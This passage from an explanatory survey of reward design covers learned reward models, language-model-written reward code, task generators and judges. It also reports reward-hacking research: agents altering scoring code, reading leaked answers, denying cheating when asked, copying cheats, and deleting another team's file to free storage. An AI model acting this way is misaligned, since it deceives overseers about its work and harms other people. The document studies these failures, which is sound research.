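Longer tasks are harder for Robometer, which receives only eight frames at a time. In a ten-minute video, the frames would be more than a minute apart, and it could miss a spill that the robot wiped up between frames. When the instruction was just to make coffee, its progress estimate often stalled or fell. Listing the steps in the instruction fixed this, but someone had to write them. In the corn task, a separate VLM split the job into stages. Cameras also can't show how firmly a gripper is holding something, and *Robometer* notes that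 the model has no training in recognising unsafe states.

RoboReward's five-point scale also reflects decisions about what people want. It rates only the final state, not how the robot got there. The labelling prompt lists still holding an object at the end as an example of a minor fault, so a robot that carries a mug to the right spot and never lets go could earn a 4 out of 5. Lee and colleagues could change this rule for all tasks at once, but anyone who uses their trained model gets the rule the team chose.

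## Language models that write reward code and invent tasks

A trained reward model such as RoboReward stores its scoring rules in billions of parameters, where nobody can read or edit them. A language model can instead write a reward as a short program, which people can inspect and an agent can run millions of times without querying the model again. It can also propose tasks, so nobody has to list the agent's goals in advance.

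### From a sentence to a program

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 a fixed set of reward terms to combine. The reward has the form

R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the gap between what the robot is doing and a target, such as the difference between its current and desired body height. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest at the target, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the penalty counts. GPT-4 first described the requested movement in words by filling in a template, then translated the description into targets and weights. A planning program searched for actions that maximised the reward, so there was no policy to train.

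The system managed 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. A baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills managed 50%. The written description helped, because when GPT-4 went straight from "open the drawer" to code, it often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-4 write any dense reward instead of limiting it to a fixed set of terms. GPT-4 received the instruction, a Python outline of the environment and a list of useful functions. The system ran each program and returned error messages to GPT-4 for correction, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents learned about as well with the generated rewards as with expert-written ones, or better.

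A reward program can run without errors and still reward something the user didn't want. Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down without specifying which way up it should be. After seeing only a video of the result, a user said which way the torso should face. GPT-4 then rewrote the reward, and the retrained robot lay down as the user intended.

*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) has a vision-language model write reward programs, so that the agent doesn't have to query the model for every reward. Agents could learn better from these dense rewards than from the environments' own sparse ones.

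### A reward program for the mug

For the task of putting a mug on a shelf, a language model might write this program, with distances in metres:

```python
def reward(gripper, mug, spot):
    reach = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(gripper, mug))
    carry = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(mug, spot))
    placed = 1 if distance(mug, spot) < 0.05 else 0
    return 0.2 * reach + 0.3 * carry + 0.5 * placed
```

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows, so `reach` is highest when the gripper is at the mug, and `carry` when the mug is at its spot. The program looks sensible, and its first two terms would guide an untrained robot through the task.

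Its flaw is that `reach` still adds reward after the robot has delivered the mug. The robot receives 0.82 per step if it puts the mug exactly on its spot and moves the gripper 30 cm away, 0.94 if it holds the mug in the air 4 cm above the spot, and 1.00 if it holds the mug on the spot. When every episode runs for a fixed time, the best policy under this reward never lets go of the mug. A person who read the program carefully could find this flaw and fix it in one line, which isn't possible with a neural network's score. But a designer with 1,000 generated programs may not read them all, and the flaw is easy to miss because it depends on how the terms interact over a whole episode.

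### Eureka's search for better rewards

Reward designers usually find such flaws by training an agent and watching what goes wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error. Eureka automates this process:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward programs.
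2. The system trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. It scores each policy with a fitness function F, which measures success at the task.
4. It keeps the program whose policy scored highest, and lists how F and each component of that program's reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats.

Each search generates 80 programs over five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so finding a single reward could take up to 400 training runs. This was practical because their simulator runs on graphics processors and can speed up training by as much as a thousand times.

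GPT-4 can use the list of components to see where to make changes. With the mug program, `reach` might stay close to its maximum throughout training while F stays at zero, which suggests that the robot never releases the mug. F alone would show only that something was wrong. On one group of nine tasks, leaving out the component values lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, they describe Eureka as matching or beating the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), so the reported figure seems to include ties, though it was still a strong result for a 2023 language model.

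Ma and colleagues trained every agent with algorithm settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned for the human rewards, which favored those rewards in the comparison. Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose each of its rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same measure that later decided the comparison.

Eureka did better still when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. In the mug program, for example, all three distances are relevant, and the mistake is in how the program adds them up.

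### Newer searches

Eureka's successors mostly change how the search chooses and revises programs. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and uses training results to decide which branch to develop next. *RDA* (2026) supplements Eureka's purely numerical feedback with images of the robot's behaviour, which it analyses to diagnose failures and check which subtasks the robot completed. In the mug example, those images would show the gripper still closed around the handle.

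These searches still take a lot of compute. In the experiments in *MLREF* (2026), which reuses modules of reward code, Eureka and RF-Agent each had a budget of 80 training runs per search. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these training runs by having a model rewrite the robot's control code after each attempt, with no reinforcement learning. This is faster, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

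The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that methods like Eureka still train a network as the policy. People can't read this network the way they can read the reward code, so they still have to test what the agent learned.

### What the code needs to know

A reward program can use only the variables it receives. The mug program needs the positions of the gripper, the mug and the spot, which a simulator supplies exactly. Xie and colleagues trained their policies in simulation for this reason, and when they moved the policies to a real arm, they had to estimate the objects' positions from camera and depth images. Yu and colleagues planned movements for a real robot, so they had to detect each object in an image and fit a three-dimensional box around it before their program could compute a reward. In a real kitchen, generated code therefore has the same weakness as hand-written code,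 because both depend on estimates of where objects are.

Eureka also needs F, a limit that *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out. The benchmark supplied F for all 29 tasks, as a success-or-failure test on 20 and a task-specific measure on the other nine. People had therefore already specified what counted as success on every task, and Eureka searched for a dense reward that helped an agent achieve it. That saves the kind of labour that went into Meta-World's 50 shaped rewards, but it can't correct a mistake in F. If F checks only that the mug is within 5 cm of its spot, the policy that never lets go gets a perfect score, and Eureka keeps the flawed program.

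Later work also relies on a supplied test of success. In RDA's version of Eureka, the prompt tells the language model that the environment's code includes the success condition, and asks for a large one-time reward when the agent meets it.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F, the numerical measure of success, may be missing or may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. This humanoid was slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it. The method worked without F, but a person had to watch the humanoid and comment on each new version.

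### Which goals to practise

An agent with a correct reward for every goal would still need to know which goals to practise. Goal GAN chose goals of intermediate difficulty, but difficulty alone isn't enough to choose by when a goal can be anything a person can describe. An agent could spend years on learnable goals that aren't worth the time, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns.

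*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combines a measure of difficulty, called learning progress, with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. Learning progress compares two running averages of the agent's success rate on a task, one of which responds faster to recent results. A large gap means the agent is currently improving or forgetting, so the agent practises that task more often. The language model predicts which other tasks a person would find interesting to learn next, given those the agent already does well. The system multiplies the practice weight of each uninteresting task by 0.001.

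They tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting more logs, and 1,023 on which the agent always failed. They ran a similar test in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

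| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, the 15 useful tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model helped the agent learn more tasks overall and more useful ones. But Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the difference between "collect wood" and "collect seven wood" is easy to spot. It would be harder to agree on what is worth learning in a household.

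In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 invented each task and wrote the test for it. For "slice the potato with the knife", the test checked that the agent saw the potato, then saw the knife, and that the potato was then sliced, but not that the agent used the knife. A task description can also contradict its test. For the random baseline, GPT-4 translated tests into descriptions, and in one published example a test for a knife in a pot became "put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave", so an agent that followed the description would get no reward.

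### Writing the world as well as the reward

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this to the environment. One language model proposes a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another writes Python code that builds the bridge in a physics simulator, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the episode if the robot falls. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it. A third model compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.

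The code also includes a separate success check, which runs after training. For "run forward", the reward might depend on speed and natural leg movement, while the check tests only whether the robot got far enough. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is harder to hack because the agent never trains on it. The check protects against an agent exploiting the details of the reward, but not against a misunderstanding of the task, because the same model writes the reward and the check. If the model interprets "cross the bridge" as reaching its midpoint, a robot that stops halfway will be rewarded and pass the check.

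In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. When 50 people judged whether the agents had succeeded, they agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. Errors in the check can add up because the system builds harder tasks from those that pass. For example, if an agent passes a bridge-crossing task without having learned to cross the bridge, the next task may add obstacles to it.

Faldor and colleagues would have preferred to judge success with a VLM, since code can't easily check whether a robot has built a castle or arranged boxes to look like an elephant, but the VLMs they tried in early 2024 weren't accurate enough. Faldor and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that training one agent on generated tasks produces a generalist.

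### SIMA 2's hand-built checks

By December 2025, Google DeepMind was using a model as the judge for a single agent in many games. The agent in *SIMA 2* is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model in Google's Gemini family, with further training on games. It sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Before the team let Gemini judge the agent, they built three kinds of check:

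| Check | What it uses | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Exact information from the program, such as object positions | Research environments and Minecraft |
| Screen and controls | Text on the screen, pixel colours and the agent's inputs | Commercial games |
| Human ratings | Five people's independent judgements of each video | Tasks in commercial games that are hard to check with a program |

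Even the simple checks took several attempts to get right. An earlier version counted a task as done as soon as the right text appeared on the screen, which an agent could trigger by accident. The team changed many checks to require the text to stay on screen for several seconds, and some checks also limited how much the agent could do after finishing the task. The previous agent, SIMA 1, scored lower under the stricter evaluation.

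SIMA 2 learned first from recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with pass-or-fail checks, as many language-model agents now do. To collect the tasks, the team placed paid participants in random game states and asked them to suggest tasks. The team also ran its checks over recorded play to find moments when someone had achieved a goal, and paired each moment with an earlier point in the game. It kept only tasks that a person could finish in time.

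The resulting agent succeeded roughly twice as often as SIMA 1 in the training games and came close to human performance. It also completed tasks from 26 of 50 types in Minecraft, which it hadn't trained on. But this stage depended on checks that people had written for each game, so a new game would need new ones.

### Gemini as task-setter and judge

The next stage removed that requirement. The team put SIMA 2 into ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never trained on, and used Gemini in two further roles. A task-setter uses the current state of the game to give the agent instructions it can probably carry out from where it is. A reward model then scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task-setter can also use the scores to assign more practice on weak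 skills.

The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. The team used a small set of recordings to adjust the rubric's wording until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts. *SIMA 2* doesn't give the rate of agreement, so it isn't clear how often a person would call an attempt that scored 50 or more a success. One rubric replaces a separate check for every task, but the team still had to decide how much an unnecessary detour should count against an agent that completed the task.

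The team first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu, so that they could measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

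The team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates a photorealistic world as the agent moves through it. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

The Gemini judge that measured all these gains also supplied the training rewards, so, as with MineCLIP, the agent may partly have learned to raise its scores without getting better at the tasks. Its lead over the human score is especially hard to interpret, because the people weren't training to satisfy the rubric and may have taken detours that it penalised.

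The strongest evidence of real improvement comes from a different test, in which people instructed SIMA 2 step by step through ASKA's technology tree, where players have to make simple things before more advanced ones. After training with the full loop, including the task-setter, SIMA 2 got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour. Players can't build a shelter in the game without the right materials, even if the attempt looks good on video. So the loop taught SIMA 2 useful skills, although this test covers only one line of progress through one game.

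### When every part makes the same mistake

The task-setter, the agent and the judge are all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. This is more likely in ASKA, which the team chose partly because it is too recent for Gemini to have much knowledge of it. Suppose Gemini misidentifies a storage barrel as a rain collector. When the barrel is in view, the task-setter tells the agent to go to the rain collector. The agent walks to the barrel, and the judge gives it a score of 90. The system records a success and trains the agent to repeat the mistake.

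If the agent and the judge each confused the two objects in 10% of episodes, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 1% of episodes, so the judge would catch most of the agent's mistakes. If they were wrong in the same episodes, the judge would catch none. Training would then appear successful, because scores would be high and the agent and judge would never disagree.

If the judge scores a skill too high, the task-setter could make the error last. It gives more practice to skills with low scores, so the agent would stop practising a skill it hasn't learned. A judge that is too harsh does less lasting damage in this respect, because the agent keeps practising a skill it already has.

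Automatic judges can accept failures more often than they reject successes, and accepting failures is the more harmful error. *PROVE* (2026) tested an automatic evaluator on 6,500 attempts at household robot tasks that people had labelled. Of its 206 errors, 160 were failures that it accepted. It wrongly accepted 5.8% of failures and wrongly rejected 1.2% of successes. In typical cases, a door was left open by a few millimetres or an appliance switched on only briefly, but the task looked finished in the last images. A task-setter that relied on scores like these might conclude that the robot could close a fridge and then set it other tasks, and the robot would keep leaving the door slightly open.

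Gemini's three roles differ in ways that should prevent some shared mistakes. The judge sees the whole attempt and doesn't have to react in real time, so it can notice things the agent missed. A judge from another model family might catch more, unless it had learned the same confusion from similar data. Comparing Gemini's scores with the on-screen checks the team had already built for ASKA, or having people rate a random sample of the attempts scored above 50, would be a more independent test. Genie 3 has no game state or menu text to check, so people would have to watch the videos.

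## Verifiers, rubrics and judges for language-model agents

An agent that writes code or fills in spreadsheets is easier to check than one that moves around a kitchen or a generated world, because a program can read its output directly. A language model also already has much of what a generalist agent needs, since it can be given any goal that someone can put into words. But improving it by reinforcement learning still requires a way to score its attempts at each task, so language-model agents need many reward functions too.

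### Passing the tests

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks the outcome and returns pass or fail. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the agent's final answer with the known one. For a coding task, it usually runs unit tests, which call parts of the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones.

Suppose an agent has to fix this function, which should return the median of a list of numbers:

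```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function works for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, it returns the larger of the two middle numbers instead of their average. The verifier runs three tests.

| List | Correct median | Original code returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

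The agent earns a reward of 1 if its edited code passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. It can read files and run the code any number of times, but only the final version determines the reward.

GRPO, a widely used learning algorithm, has the agent attempt the same task many times during training and compares the rewards. Suppose a passing attempt earns 1 and a failing attempt earns 0. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them.

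The agent needed no instructions for fixing the function and no dense reward to guide it. The tests are still a proxy for correctness, though. A version that sorts the original list instead of a copy would pass all three, but the rest of the program may need that list in its original order.

### Why maths and code came first

Reinforcement learning for language models has worked best where rewards are verifiable, as in maths and coding, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. As with Go and Atari games, much of the scoring in these fields already existed. Textbooks and competitions come with answers, and programmers had written large numbers of unit tests for their own use. Maths problems often don't need an environment, because the agent can work them out in text.

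A verifier like this has none of a neural network's blind spots, but it checks very little. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a model can earn it by guessing and then making up an argument. Similarly, several programs may pass the same tests when only one is well designed.

Pass rates can greatly overstate how many tasks an agent solves legitimately. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 cybersecurity exercises to 22 models and audited the record of every run. With no instruction against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when passes obtained by cheating were excluded. More than a third of the passes were therefore false positives. The exercises checked only whether the agent had the right answer, not how it got it.

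### A grader for each kind of work

Most office work doesn't come with tests. Barber and Denain gathered answers for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments. They define an environment as the software the agent acts in, and a task as an instruction together with a grader. For example, the environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website, and the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates, with a grader that checks the agent's answer. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, the grader might compare the agent's table with a finished one.

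As in Meta-World and MineDojo, developers can reuse some of what they build for one task in the next. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. But a grader for rental listings can't mark a spreadsheet, so developers have to build more for each new kind of task.

Building training environments for agents has become an industry. Specialised startups build many of them, and companies that used to sell human-labelled data now sell environments too. The labs also have their own teams, and makers of office software are natural partners for training agents on their products. Investors put $40 million into one startup, Bespoke Labs, in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

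Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of copying a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the typical price per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The real number would be lower, because some of the money would go on the environments themselves and Anthropic might not spend the full amount. Even so, the scale is far larger than that of Meta-World, which has 50 hand-written rewards.

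Developers who buy cheap tasks may lose more money than they save. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of training on one task by assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this argument, and the result depends heavily on the assumed length of an attempt. But if the estimate is even roughly right, training on a badly graded task can waste more money than the task cost to build.

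Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and said that getting a grader right takes many rounds of revision. They also wanted tasks that the agent can solve at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including at least one success, which is enough for the agent to learn something.

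Harder tasks require more reliable graders. Suppose an agent solves a hard task legitimately in 2% of attempts and exploits a flaw in the grader in another 1%. A third of the rewarded attempts then reinforce the exploit. If the agent solved the task legitimately half the time, the same flaw would account for only about one rewarded attempt in 50. Graders therefore need to be most reliable on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which are also the ones developers most want to train on.

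### Marking answers against a rubric

A program can't check whether medical advice is sound or a report is well argued. One simple alternative is to have a language model act as the judge and rate each answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave the judge a list of criteria for each question. Their basic reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. A verifier is the special case with one criterion, which a program checks.

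A stronger language model wrote the rubrics, usually working from a reference answer. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and Gunjal and colleagues weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The calculated dose for full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. Here is a shortened version of the rubric, with two imaginary answers.

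| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the working | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
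| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Answer A is very clear, but at the end it mistakenly says 1,500 units instead of 150. Answer B is terse and safe. The rubric includes the most important criterion, but the weighted sum still ranks A, the dangerous answer, higher. Vamplew and colleagues found this weakness in weighted sums generally, which cannot make one requirement a veto.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which leaves the weight of each failure to the judge. This version did best overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

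They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. All the rubric results below use the single-rating version.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
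| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as human-written ones. This greatly reduces the human work, but someone still has to supply good reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the rubric will penalize correct answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on feedback from subject-matter experts.

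The HealthBench scores probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't have this problem. On that test, the rubric-trained model did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on plain ratings. This gain is smaller than the 31% in the main HealthBench comparison, but it is better evidence that the model learned more than how to get high scores from its judge.

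Pitfalls were hard for a model to write. In another comparison, removing them from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating how the trained model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and expertise. The designer in *Inverse Reward Design* faced much the same problem when they wrote a reward function without thinking of lava.

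Rubrics can also help where a verifier exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument that a check of the final answer would miss. It also cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

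### Critiques and self-grading

Some judges write a critique of an answer before they score it. The judge bases its score partly on this critique, so it can use the critique to work through a calculation or look for a missing step. Researchers can also read the critique to see why an answer scored badly. Gunjal and colleagues note that these reward models perform better but require a lot of annotation, because people or other models have to supply examples of good judgements.

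Critiques also make each reward take more time and compute. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 questions, and their training used 16 answers per question, so one pass through it takes about 320,000 judgements. A 200-word critique for each would total about 64 million words. A critique can also be wrong, as Gemini's description of the failed drawer attempt was.

A model can grade its own outputs, either by acting as its own judge or by using its confidence as the reward. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and high probabilities for the words it chose indicate confidence. Self-grading needs no reference answers, so people only have to supply the questions. It can make a model that is usually right more consistent. But if the model is most confident in a wrong answer, training will make that answer more common. People therefore still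 need a separate test to tell whether the model has improved or only become more confident.

Wang and colleagues point out that a reward from any AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and biases. SIMA 2 and its Gemini judge could share mistakes, and this problem is most extreme when a model grades itself.

### One reward function or forty thousand?

In the training code, a rubric grader is a single reward function that takes a question, an answer and a list of criteria, and returns a number. But Gunjal and colleagues' two datasets contain about 40,800 such lists, with some 305,000 criteria in total. They also tried one fixed list for every question, with criteria such as whether the answer was concise and correct. It did worse than the question-specific lists because it missed what each question required and which mistakes were likely.

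By that measure, a rubric grader is many reward functions that share a judge. Models can now write the rubrics. Having a model write them without reference answers raised the HealthBench score from 23.9% to 32.0%, two-thirds of the gain achieved with reference answers. The model supplied most of the useful detail itself, including decisions about what a good medical answer should contain.

A single scale has worked better for some physical tasks. RoboReward uses the same five-point scale for every instruction, and SIMA 2's judge used one rubric for everything in ASKA. This is probably because "open the drawer" already describes success, whereas a medical question doesn't describe a good answer. When an instruction leaves out more of the standard, more of it has to be supplied separately for each task.

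### Cheating when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often language-model agents exploit weak graders when they could do the work honestly. It covers four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each has six steps. Thaman placed some grading material where the agent could reach it, as is common in practice.

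A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the answers. Separately, a set of rules searched the record of each run for cheating, such as reading leaked answers, faking intermediate results or altering the scoring code, so a run could have a correct answer and still be flagged for cheating. Thaman reviewed by hand 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't, and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

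The 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, cheated in between 0% and 13.9% of cases. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap on all four kinds of work.

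This is good evidence that heavy reinforcement learning can go together with more cheating, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on V3's example answers, which may have taught V3 some restraint. Thaman found the same pattern within other companies' models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.9% and its reasoning model o3 at 11.8%. High capability doesn't always come with cheating, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of all 13 models, at 88.5%, and no detected cheating on the standard tasks.

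When Thaman made tasks harder to complete honestly without changing the opportunities to cheat, all 13 models cheated more often. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%. The second increase is too small to mean much by itself, but a rise in every model is hard to attribute to chance. A developer who tests a grader only on easy tasks may therefore overestimate how secure it is.

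Thaman reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and checking each step more strictly. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the detected cheating therefore depended on ordinary faults that a careful engineer can fix without defining the goal better. The true rates could be higher, because the detection rules may miss new kinds of cheating.

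Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or model judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. Asking the agent whether it cheated is not reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

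Catching a cheat may not stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. In another experiment, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

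### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. They cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

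| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates vary nearly as much among Google's models as across the whole tracker, so the developer alone is a poor guide to a model's rate. The tracker can't show how much of the difference comes from training rewards, because it tests finished models and the trade in training environments is largely private. Its rates also aren't comparable with Thaman's, because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

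Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A verifier that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

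## What happens when an agent optimises a learned reward

A developer who finds agents exploiting a weak unit test can fix the test, but faults in a learned reward are harder to find. A good enough reward model might have so few faults that it could replace many written rewards. For that to work, the model has to recognise when a goal has been achieved and stay accurate in the situations the agent reaches during training. Training also must not steer the agent towards the model's remaining mistakes.

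### A robot that never places the nut

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a vision-language model as the only source of reward for Assemble-Nut, a Meta-World task in which a simulated arm picks up a nut and places it on a peg. At every step, they asked the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B whether the robot had finished, and gave the agent a reward of 1 for each yes. The agent collected more reward as training went on, but it never put the nut on the peg. The model often answered yes as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

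Their method, Demo2Reward, tries to prevent this by rewriting the instruction before training starts. It needs a few successful demonstrations, with labels showing when the task was complete. It cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different points, so some clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM looks at clips that the first one misjudged and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the proposal if it improves this score:

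score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The second weight is small because Gumbsch and colleagues cared most about avoiding false positives. Under the final instruction for moving a can into a container, a clip passes only if the can is fully seated in a compartment and the gripper has let go and stopped moving. The table gives the rates on clips from three demonstrations per task.

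| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The rates after tuning are probably too favourable, because they were measured on the same clips the system used to choose each instruction. Tuning also made the VLM miss more successes on two of the tasks. For the square nut, it accepted only one finished clip in 15.

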